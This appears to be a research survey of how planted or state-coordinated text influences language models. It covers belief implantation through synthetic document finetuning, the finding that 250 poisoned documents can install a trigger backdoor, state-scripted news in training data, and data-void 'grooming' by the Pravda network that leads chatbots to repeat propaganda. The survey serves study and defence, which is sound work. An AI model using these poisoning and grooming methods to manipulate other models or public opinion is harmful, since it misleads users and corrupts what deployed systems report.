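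When planted text made up 10% of the corpus, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% at a 50% share, and to more than 55% at a share of 90 or 100%. Typically, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither the correct option nor the planted one. Excluding these, the planted answer made up roughly 7 to 14% of the rest at a 10% share and 36 to 51% at a 50% share. This is close to what one would expect if the models' answers depended only on how often each answer appeared in the new texts. The original training data presumably mentioned cheetahs many times, but this seems to have given the models little protection. Answers about well-known, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones.

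The models' behavior resembles counting only on average. On individual questions, they typically kept the correct answer for a long time and then switched abruptly. When trained only on false texts, they first shifted visibly after about a thousand training steps. Scores on a common-sense test also dropped sharply, much more than in control runs without false text, and the models' explanations of the wrong answers eventually broke down into repetition. Some of the errors at high doses of false text may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from a new belief. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but unclear replies were more common than in English.

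In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on political material from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written largely by the language model Grok. Both sets covered the same 52,304 articles. Simulated users with different political orientations then debated each copy over five turns on statements from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social views. Other language models judged whether the copy accepted or reinforced the user's arguments.

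After training on Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B endorsed the arguments of left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than those of right-leaning users. After training on Grokipedia, it endorsed left-leaning users' arguments 1.2 points less often than right-leaning users'. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. These figures are adjusted for other differences between the conversations, such as how far the model's starting position was from the user's.

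Synthetic text can therefore change whose political arguments a model accepts. The experiment used tens of thousands of articles, so it provides little evidence about the effect of smaller amounts. The two encyclopedias probably also differ in style and sources, so political slant may not explain the whole change.

### How firmly planted facts take hold

Safety researchers sometimes plant false facts in models, for example to study how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the false fact as true, and then train another model on them. They say a model "believes" the fact if it behaves as though the fact were true.

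*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the fact affected the model's output on tasks that went well beyond repeating it. For example, after planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

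The planted facts usually influenced these tasks. The model also kept them when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. A model given the same fact in a prompt behaved similarly at first but often dropped the fact when challenged. The exceptions were planted claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A model might use that law to solve physics problems but identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

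The researchers also tried to tell planted facts from real ones by analysing the models' internal activity. In a separate test on a smaller model, their detector recognised most of the planted facts. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about earlier events that could easily have happened. These were the most plausible of the planted facts.

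In more recent work, training still has a stronger effect than prompts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each of which stated its fact at the top, so that a single model would accept any new fact placed in the same position. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. But when questions assumed the truth, models that were each trained on documents about one false fact held on to that fact more often than the single model did. These separately trained models also became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

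A false poll result resembles the planted facts that models adopted most firmly, because it is plausible and may not contradict anything the model has already learned. Documents repeating that 62% of a town supports a bypass could probably plant that figure as effectively as a false oven temperature. However, synthetic content doesn't have to state a figure. It may consist of hundreds of posts whose supposed writers each say they support the bypass, and the model would then have to infer a majority. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts and say they did not study value-laden beliefs.

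In all the experiments that added text to an existing model, the planted text came last, with no post-training to weaken its effect. Models usually see web text earlier in training, and in the runs by Graf and colleagues, post-training then removed most of the planted text's effect. The results for facts and encyclopedias therefore show what concentrated, late training can do. A few comments in a web crawl are likely to have a much smaller effect.

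### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger but not a majority

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters to find out how many planted documents it takes to install a backdoor. Each planted document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

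The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the larger training set didn't weaken the attack. In other tests, with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, the number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

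The planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow the trigger string, because the string appears nowhere else in the training data, however much other text there is. On a question such as whether to restrict immigration, planted posts would have to shift the balance of an enormous amount of existing text on every side. The trigger-string result therefore doesn't show that 250 posts could change what a model reports as public opinion.

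Suppose 30% of the existing texts on a question support a view, and someone adds 250 texts that all support it. If there are a million existing texts, a model that followed the counting formula would raise its estimate by less than 0.02 percentage points. If there are 1,000, it would raise the estimate from 30% to 44%. A fixed number of documents could therefore matter a great deal for a local dispute but hardly at all for a national one. This is an inference from how Souly and colleagues' attack works, because they did not test opinions.

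The results for car and aircraft brands fit this explanation. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage of planted text is 20 times as many tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. In the base models, the amount of planted text predicts the effect better than its share of the training data. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 520,000 moved the largest by 11.2, although the share was ten times lower. With 2.6 million tokens the smallest model moved by 18.6 points, and with 5.2 million the largest moved by 18.7. One likely reason is that few web pages compare Citroën with Renault on rough roads, so even a large training set contains little text that competes with the planted answers.

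Zhang and colleagues also found that a trigger still worked after post-training when planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens. They tested planted preferences and facts only at 0.1%. Warnings that a tiny fraction of poisoned data is enough to control a model are usually based on the trigger experiments, so they shouldn't be applied to models' estimates of majority opinion.

### What matters besides the number of texts

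A model trained on contradictory texts could favour the claim it has seen more often, so earlier experiments held the number of texts equal to find out what else matters. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of biographical details, such as two birth dates. They trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on five texts for each version. When one version was written in newspaper style and the other as social media posts, the model favoured the newspaper's details in 60.7% of tests. When the versions differed in spelling quality, it favoured the details from the correctly spelled texts in 59.5% of tests. In a second family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

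These preferences depended on which texts agreed with the rest of the data. In a second experiment, some people had both a newspaper-style and a novel-style biography, along with neutral texts that supported one version or the other. The researchers then tested the model on different people, who had no supporting texts. When the neutral texts had supported both styles equally, the model's usual preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten neutral texts had supported the novel-style version, the preference reversed. The model had apparently learned which style was more reliable and applied this to new people.

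Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had found a similar effect with named sources. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots by two fictional news outlets that always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20. When the unsourced descriptions had matched one outlet for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model repeated that outlet's description for 92% of the remaining 20. When they had matched it for 90% or 100%, the model repeated that outlet's description at least 98% of the time. Both outlets had made the same number of claims about the remaining 20, so the number of texts can't explain the result.

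Both studies used older models and small, artificial datasets in which every text clearly showed its source or style. Later work by Krestnikov removed such labels and varied whether the errors followed a pattern. Models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters gave correct solutions to mathematics problems 5 percentage points more than an even share of the probability when the errors had no learnable pattern, but 7 points less when the model could learn which error would appear with which problem. Training therefore did not filter out patterned errors in these larger models either.

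None of this research tested whether many texts from a weak source outweigh one from a strong source during training. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can make a weak source outweigh a strong one in prompts. A model that has learned to distrust anonymous comments might not be swayed by many synthetic ones, but the experiments with facts can't show whether that's true.

Opinions also differ from facts in how they conflict. Two different birth dates for the same person can't both be correct, so the model has to resolve the conflict. But Ann may sincerely support a bypass in one post while Bob sincerely opposes it in another, and a good estimate of local opinion has to take both into account. Agreement with the rest of the data is a useful sign that a factual claim is accurate, but a model that used it to discount unusual opinions would make minorities look even smaller than they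 are. Claims such as "most people here support the bypass" are more like the facts in these experiments, because they can be false and can contradict one another.

### The missing experiment

The training experiments measured preferences, factual answers, reactions to arguments and responses to triggers. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on text from a synthetic crowd and then asked it what percentage of the public holds the crowd's view. The closest work, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), trains models on real survey results to improve their predictions of public opinion. Unlike text from a synthetic crowd, those results are evidence of how many people hold a view.

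Researchers could fill this gap with invented towns, which would let them control all the text about a dispute and keep planted text off the real web. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 posts about a proposed bypass, each by a different resident, and 30% of the posts support it. Researchers would then train copies of the same model on these posts, adding different text for each copy.

| Addition to the 1,000 posts | Question it would answer |
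|---|---|
| Nothing | What does the model estimate without a crowd? |
| 430 supportive posts from 430 new accounts | Does a crowd move the estimate? |
| The same 430 posts from one account | Does the model count texts or authors? |
| 430 posts claiming that most residents support the bypass | Do claims about the majority have a different effect from personal opinions? |
| 430 supportive posts from new accounts and a report of a poll showing 30% support | Does a poll protect the estimate? |

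With the second addition, synthetic posts make up 30% of the texts, and a model that only counted would raise its estimate from 30 to 51%. The same would happen with the third if it counted texts. If it counted authors instead, the estimate would stay near 30%, because only one new person had spoken. The results would be easier to compare across questions if researchers divided the measured change by the change that counting predicts:

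λ = (q₁ − q₀) / (s(b − p))

q₀ is the model's estimate without the crowd, and q₁ is its estimate with the crowd. The letters s and b mean the same as in the counting formula, and p is the view's share of the human-written texts. A λ of 1 means the model moved as far as counting predicts, and 0 means the crowd had no effect. If counting predicted a rise of 21 percentage points and the estimate rose from 35% to 42%, λ would be 7/21, or one third.

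Researchers should ask each model three questions about every dispute: whether the town should build the bypass, a factual question about it, and what percentage of residents support it. The answers would show whether planted text can change a model's preference without changing its majority estimate, or the reverse. Researchers should also compare direct percentages with the answers of simulated residents, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training affects the two methods differently. Asking for a percentage also avoids comparing one correct sentence with one wrong sentence, which Krestnikov showed can exaggerate a model's preference when the wrong answer has many possible wordings. One model assigned 59% of the probability to correct solutions but favoured them in 87% of such pairs.

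Some towns could have 100 original posts and 43 synthetic ones, and others 10,000 and 4,300, to separate the effect of the number of planted texts from the effect of their share. Equal effects would mean the share matters, as the counting formula assumes. Larger effects in the towns with more posts would suggest the amount matters too. Other towns should receive no synthetic posts, so that researchers can check whether the training changed majority estimates in general. The damage that Churina and colleagues observed makes this control especially important.

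Researchers would need about 90 disputes to have a good chance of detecting an average shift of 3 percentage points if the difference between two models' estimates typically varied by 10 points from one dispute to the next. They should also add the planted text during pretraining and measure its effect before and after post-training.

Choosing the model's size would be difficult. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-chip computers to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so many runs of that size are feasible. But even open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters estimate survey results poorly, and a much smaller one might not give meaningful percentages. A reasonable compromise would be to continue pretraining a larger base model and then post-train it, although the planted text would then come later in training than it would in a model trained from scratch.

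Planted texts would probably have the largest effect on questions about invented towns, because the model would have no other information about those towns. A second set of questions, about real issues, should therefore range from heavily polled national issues to obscure ones, with the same number of planted texts for each. If older polls and human-written text make the model's majority estimate harder to shift, λ should be lowest for the national issues.

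## Audits of deployed models: the case of state-controlled media

Outsiders cannot remove a campaign's text from a commercial chatbot's training data and retrain the chatbot to see how its answers change. They can only look for traces of the text in open training data and in the chatbot's answers. The most complete attempt so far is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers traced news that the Chinese state writes or selects, and measured how favourably models describe governments. They did not ask the models what share of citizens support those governments.

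### One author, many newspapers

China's Publicity Department (the Communist Party's propaganda office) and other central bodies send articles to newspapers, which must print them. The papers change the text slightly and publish it under their own names. An earlier study by part of the same team, *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), found that on 90% of days between 2012 and 2022, the vast majority of party newspapers carried some of this scripted news. According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford summary of that study, scripted articles make up more than half of all articles during sensitive political events. They also made up about 10% of the homepage articles on Sina.com, a popular news portal, between 2012 and 2019.

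When fifty newspapers print the same script, it looks as if fifty editors reached the same judgement, which makes scripted news a kind of synthetic crowd. Unlike a bot network's output, it is largely written by people, and most of it appeared before ChatGPT existed. It was written for readers in China, and Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on language models has so far been unintentional. Nor is a newspaper article presented as an ordinary citizen's opinion, as a bot's post is. The Chinese state can also delete opposing text, which a bot network can't do.

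For their six studies, the researchers combined 530,694 scripted articles with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and shows approved news. They call the combined set *state-coordinated media*.

### State phrasing in training data

In the first study, researchers searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset built from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences in its 189 million Chinese-language documents with those in the state-coordinated articles, and scored the overlap from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). They counted scores of at least 0.2 as matches. In a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one research assistant judged that 86% involved copying, and another judged that 95% did.

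About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the subject. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall average. The matching text remained in CulturaX even after deduplication.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site, and a site for reading novels. Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, so they would have missed pages like these.

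The researchers found 41 matches for every document from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but they counted matches on any site and Wikipedia documents only on Wikipedia itself. When they also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the article they matched, and the researchers think that the spread of standard official phrases explains more matches than reprinting does. The 24% is therefore the share of pages that contain official wording, and some of those pages may quote it critically.

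Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study tested whether their models could complete official phrases from memory. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave the first half of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A completion counted as memorized if it differed from the original ending in fewer than about 40% of its characters. By this standard, the models had memorized from 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. They had no higher rates for 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, including website disclaimers.

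Some of the state phrases are political formulas, such as a list of official doctrines that begins with "Deng Xiaoping Theory". A model could have learned these from speeches and government documents, so the researchers also tested the models on three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripts. The models reproduced some of those as well. This is good evidence that commercial developers trained their models on state-coordinated text, but it doesn't show that the text affected the models' answers about politics.

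### Training a model on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages with little or no overlap with state-coordinated text. They then gave every copy the same brief post-training, almost all in English.

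The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. After training on just 6,400 scripted texts, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less than the scripted texts did.

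For example, copies given ten times as much training were asked whether China is an autocracy. The model without extra training and the copy trained on web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripts answered that China is a democracy.

The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative part of this experiment, because without it the change might be explained simply by training on more Chinese text or on Chinese newspapers. The researchers matched the two sets of articles by year, length and broad topic, so differences in these can't explain why the scripts had a larger effect. But the topics were very broad (one was local politics), and the scripts may have covered more flattering events within them. The comparison also understates the total effect of state control, because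 the state also controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles.

The researchers removed duplicates from both sets before training, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of the scripts' content. It didn't test whether a script is more persuasive when many newspapers print it than when only one does.

The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the government, but it doesn't show how much such news has changed the answers of commercial models such as ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) showed the same general pattern as Llama 2. However, Llama 2's training data contained relatively little other Chinese text to counter the scripts, and the model was trained on the scripts last, which probably gave them extra weight. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese.

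The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script used in the training articles. It was also large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. The researchers could use this difference to look for the same influence in commercial models. If those models had learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

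### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study found this difference. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what random guessing would produce.

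The researchers then extended the test to more models and questions, and used language models as judges. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China in 73% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 69% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

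Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people actually ask, so the fifth study used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The researchers estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such requests, 30% asked for information or an opinion, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay. The slant could therefore end up in text that people submit or publish as their own.

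### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, including Iceland, Poland, Türkiye and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In such a language, one government's control of the media could affect much of the available text. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, once in English and once in the national language. They compared the difference in tone between the English and national-language answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders.

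In countries with the least press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced English with Spanish, and when they used other measures of media freedom. It generally did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so the explanation can't be that answers in some languages are warmer towards every country.

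### Results for newer models

The team later repeated three of the studies with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 countries (the original 37 and China), the correlation between press freedom and pro-government tone in the national language, relative to English, was −0.89. Press freedom therefore statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries. The correlation measures how consistently the difference in tone follows press freedom, not how large the difference is. In *Model Audit* (2026), which covers the questions about China, all nine models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

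These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the team changed how it handled refusals. In the original studies, it treated a refusal like any other answer, and refusals usually lost the comparison. When it repeated the work, it dropped any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. DeepSeek's remaining answers may give a misleading picture if it refused mainly the most sensitive questions.

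The newer models also completed official phrases from memory much more often than the older ones. This fits earlier findings that larger models memorize more, but part of the increase may come from the test. As *Memorization Evidence* (2026) explains, the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much. The team also counted a match anywhere in the output, which gives longer outputs more chances to match. Comparing phrases within the same model avoids this problem, and in that comparison the newer models still completed official phrases at least as often as general web phrases.

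Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss pro-government bias. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable. In *Cross-Model Audit* (2026), the team compared models with one another, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. State media may therefore have had a strong influence even when the difference between languages is small. But a favourable tone in both languages could also come from a Chinese developer adjusting the model to comply with Chinese regulations.

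### Other explanations for the difference between languages

Only the training experiment with Llama shows that state-written text caused a change in a model. The search of CulturaX and the phrase completions show that such text gets into training data. The comparisons of Chinese and English answers show that the language of a question affects the answer, but not why, and the comparison of countries shows only a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies.

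The main alternative is that language communities hold different opinions. If people who write in Chinese sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English, a model could learn the difference from honest posts. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language, and that the differences resembled those in public opinion, UN votes and aid to Ukraine. Either state media or sincere disagreement could have caused this pattern, and the study did not trace the answers back to training data. In the Llama experiment, even ordinary Chinese web pages made answers more favourable, which could reflect sincere opinion or the censorship of critics.

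These explanations also overlap, because state media influence what people believe and later write. Comparing countries with similar trust in government but different levels of press freedom could help separate them. If the difference in tone still followed press freedom, sincere opinion would be a less likely explanation. This would be hard to do, because people in unfree countries may not tell pollsters what they think.

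Models might also adapt their answers to who the user seems to be. A question in Vietnamese suggests a Vietnamese user, and post-training can teach a model to give answers that its users will like. Comparing answers across languages does not rule this out. Researchers could test it by asking in English and telling the model that the user lives in Vietnam.

A shortage of training text is a weaker explanation. Turkmen and Tajik have relatively little text online and are spoken in countries with little press freedom, but Icelandic and Estonian are also small languages, and their countries have a free press.

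A smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries partly avoids the problem that differences in public opinion could explain the results, because health authorities set these schedules. Waight and colleagues report that it "strongly" suggests that institutions other than state media can also influence models, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. However, the study concerns factual information and doesn't show that state media caused the differences in political tone.

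State media probably explain at least part of the difference for China, where the researchers found state media text in training data and showed that training on it can change a model. The evidence is weaker for the other 37 countries, because nobody has run the same training experiment with their state media.

### From a favourable tone to a majority estimate

The six studies asked models questions such as whether a leader is good or a country's courts are fair. None asked what share of citizens support their government. The closest question to one about public opinion was whether an institution "represents the people", but answering it still means judging the institution.

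Scripted news could nevertheless affect majority estimates. Articles may contain claims that the public supports a policy, and a model could learn these claims as facts. A model that has become more favourable to a government might also overestimate how many citizens view it favourably, as in the false consensus effect. Or its estimates might simply reflect the number of favourable texts in its training data.

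The counting formula shows roughly how much this last possibility could matter. Suppose that 60% of citizens approve of an institution, and that 24% of the texts about it are scripted and all favourable. If the other texts matched public opinion, counting would give an estimate of 70% (0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24). If censorship had removed so much criticism that 90% of the other texts were favourable, the estimate would be 92%, or 90% without any scripts. In this made-up example, deleting critical text has a much larger effect than adding scripts.

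Researchers could test the link by asking each retrained copy of Llama, and commercial models, what percentage of Chinese citizens trust the central government, in both Chinese and English. Because the question is about the same people in either language, sincere disagreement between Chinese and English speakers would be a less convincing explanation for different answers. If a model answered 90% in Chinese and 70% in English, at least one answer would be wrong, but the difference could still come from polls that only one language's media had reported. If the estimate rose as Llama was trained on more scripts, and rose less when it was trained on unscripted news instead, that would be much stronger evidence that the scripts were responsible.

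## Audits of chatbots that search the web

A web page can influence a chatbot's answers through retrieval within days of being published, whereas text has to be online well before a model's release to influence it through training. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies passages from some of them into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training, usually with links to some of the pages. A page stops influencing answers, without any change to the model, when its owner deletes it, the search engine ranks it lower or the chatbot's developer blocks it.

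A campaign therefore has far less text to compete with, because *s* in the counting formula is now its share of only the pages the chatbot fetches. If the chatbot fetches ten pages and the campaign wrote six of them, *s* is 0.6.

### The alarm over the Pravda network

*LLM grooming* means publishing text to influence language models rather than human readers. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network's articles were probably flooding training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later found the network's articles in Common Crawl and said its purpose is almost certainly to influence models.

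*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. This figure, which made the network famous, measures the chatbots' answers, not their training data. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day, and quoted a Moscow-based propagandist who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

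According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*, the audit used 15 false stories spread by the network. The chatbots debunked them in 48.2% of answers, repeated them in 33%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. The 33% doesn't measure the network's influence, because its sites copy stories that also appear elsewhere, and a chatbot could have found the same claim without them. To isolate the network's effect, auditors would have to compare answers with and without its pages in the search results.

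### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure a few weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On one day in April 2025, they gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

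They attribute the Pravda citations to *data voids*, subjects that few credible pages cover. If only Pravda sites mention a particular secret laboratory, a search for it will return Pravda sites. Their evidence is a breakdown of the answers by type of prompt, with 32 answers to each prompt.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
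| Five that closely matched very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three about broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

The researchers argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its sites should have turned up for every type of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set.

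The pattern fits their explanation, but it is based on 13 prompts, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. If all 34 did, Copilot cited the network in over 40% of its 80 answers to the ten specific prompts, which is much less reassuring than 8%.

Part of the disagreement is about what grooming means. Alyukov and colleagues mainly test whether Pravda's text has had a broad effect on the models. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about "retrieved data", and a commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, uses the term for attempts to influence either training or search. Under this wider definition, filling a data void counts as grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operator trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is a fair argument about the operators' intentions, but a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day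 will fill many voids without aiming at any of them, and someone who asks about one of those subjects gets the same answer whether or not the void was filled deliberately.

### How the choice of questions drives the results

Later audits have produced rates from under 10% to about 70%, largely because the auditors asked different questions.

GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, reports rates at the high end of these audits in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media don't cover. GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times: whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI had not happened. The replies ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Across all questions, Claude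 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them.

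The largest audit, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), found one of the lowest rates of propaganda. They built software that generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They used it to put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three from each model per question. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report that under 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was lower still for questions based on news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

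| Audit | Basis of the questions | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from Pravda | Repeats the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Specific and widely debunked claims | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one propaganda organisation | Supports or amplifies the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
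| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Aligns with the narrative | Under 10% |

None of these rates tells us how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. That also depends on the fraction *w* of their questions that fall into data voids:

R = w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂

Here r₁ is the rate of repetition for questions in data voids and r₂ is the rate for all others. Suppose that 1% of questions about the war fall into voids, and that chatbots repeat a false claim in 70% of answers to those and 1% of answers to the rest. The overall rate R would be 1.7%. Both the 70% and the 1.7% would be correct, but the first covers only questions in voids and the second covers all questions about the war. Good data on *w*, the share of questions that fall into voids, would have to come from the companies that run the chatbots, which is why Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish aggregate figures on what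 people ask.

A low overall rate is also less reassuring when chatbots estimate majority opinion, because local and recent disputes without polls are more likely than a heavily reported war to be data voids, topics on which searches return little reliable information.

### Russian questions, Russian sources

*LLM grooming, measured* (2026), a study by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on well-documented subjects, where the data-void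 theory would predict the fewest, so data voids don't explain all of them.

During Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of chatbots' Russian-language answers cited Russian state outlets. A simpler explanation than a campaign aimed at voters is that these outlets publish much of what a search in Russian finds. The researchers reached a similar conclusion, because one would expect such a campaign to raise the rate before the election, and it did not rise.

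Language seemed to matter much less in an earlier audit by the think tank ISD, which asked four chatbots questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian about the war. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources with links to the Russian state. An article in Ridl, which covers Russian politics, describes the effect of language in ISD's audit as marginal. But ISD did not ask questions in Russian, so the two audits' results are compatible.

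These differences between languages resemble those that Waight and colleagues found and traced to training data. For a chatbot that searches the web, both training data and search results could contribute. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help separate their effects.

### What a citation shows

Many auditors count citations because links are easy to count. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) measured only citations, on the grounds that no universal standard for bias exists. A citation shows that the chatbot linked to a page, which can therefore reach users, but not whether the answer adopted the page's claims, rejected them or took them from somewhere else.

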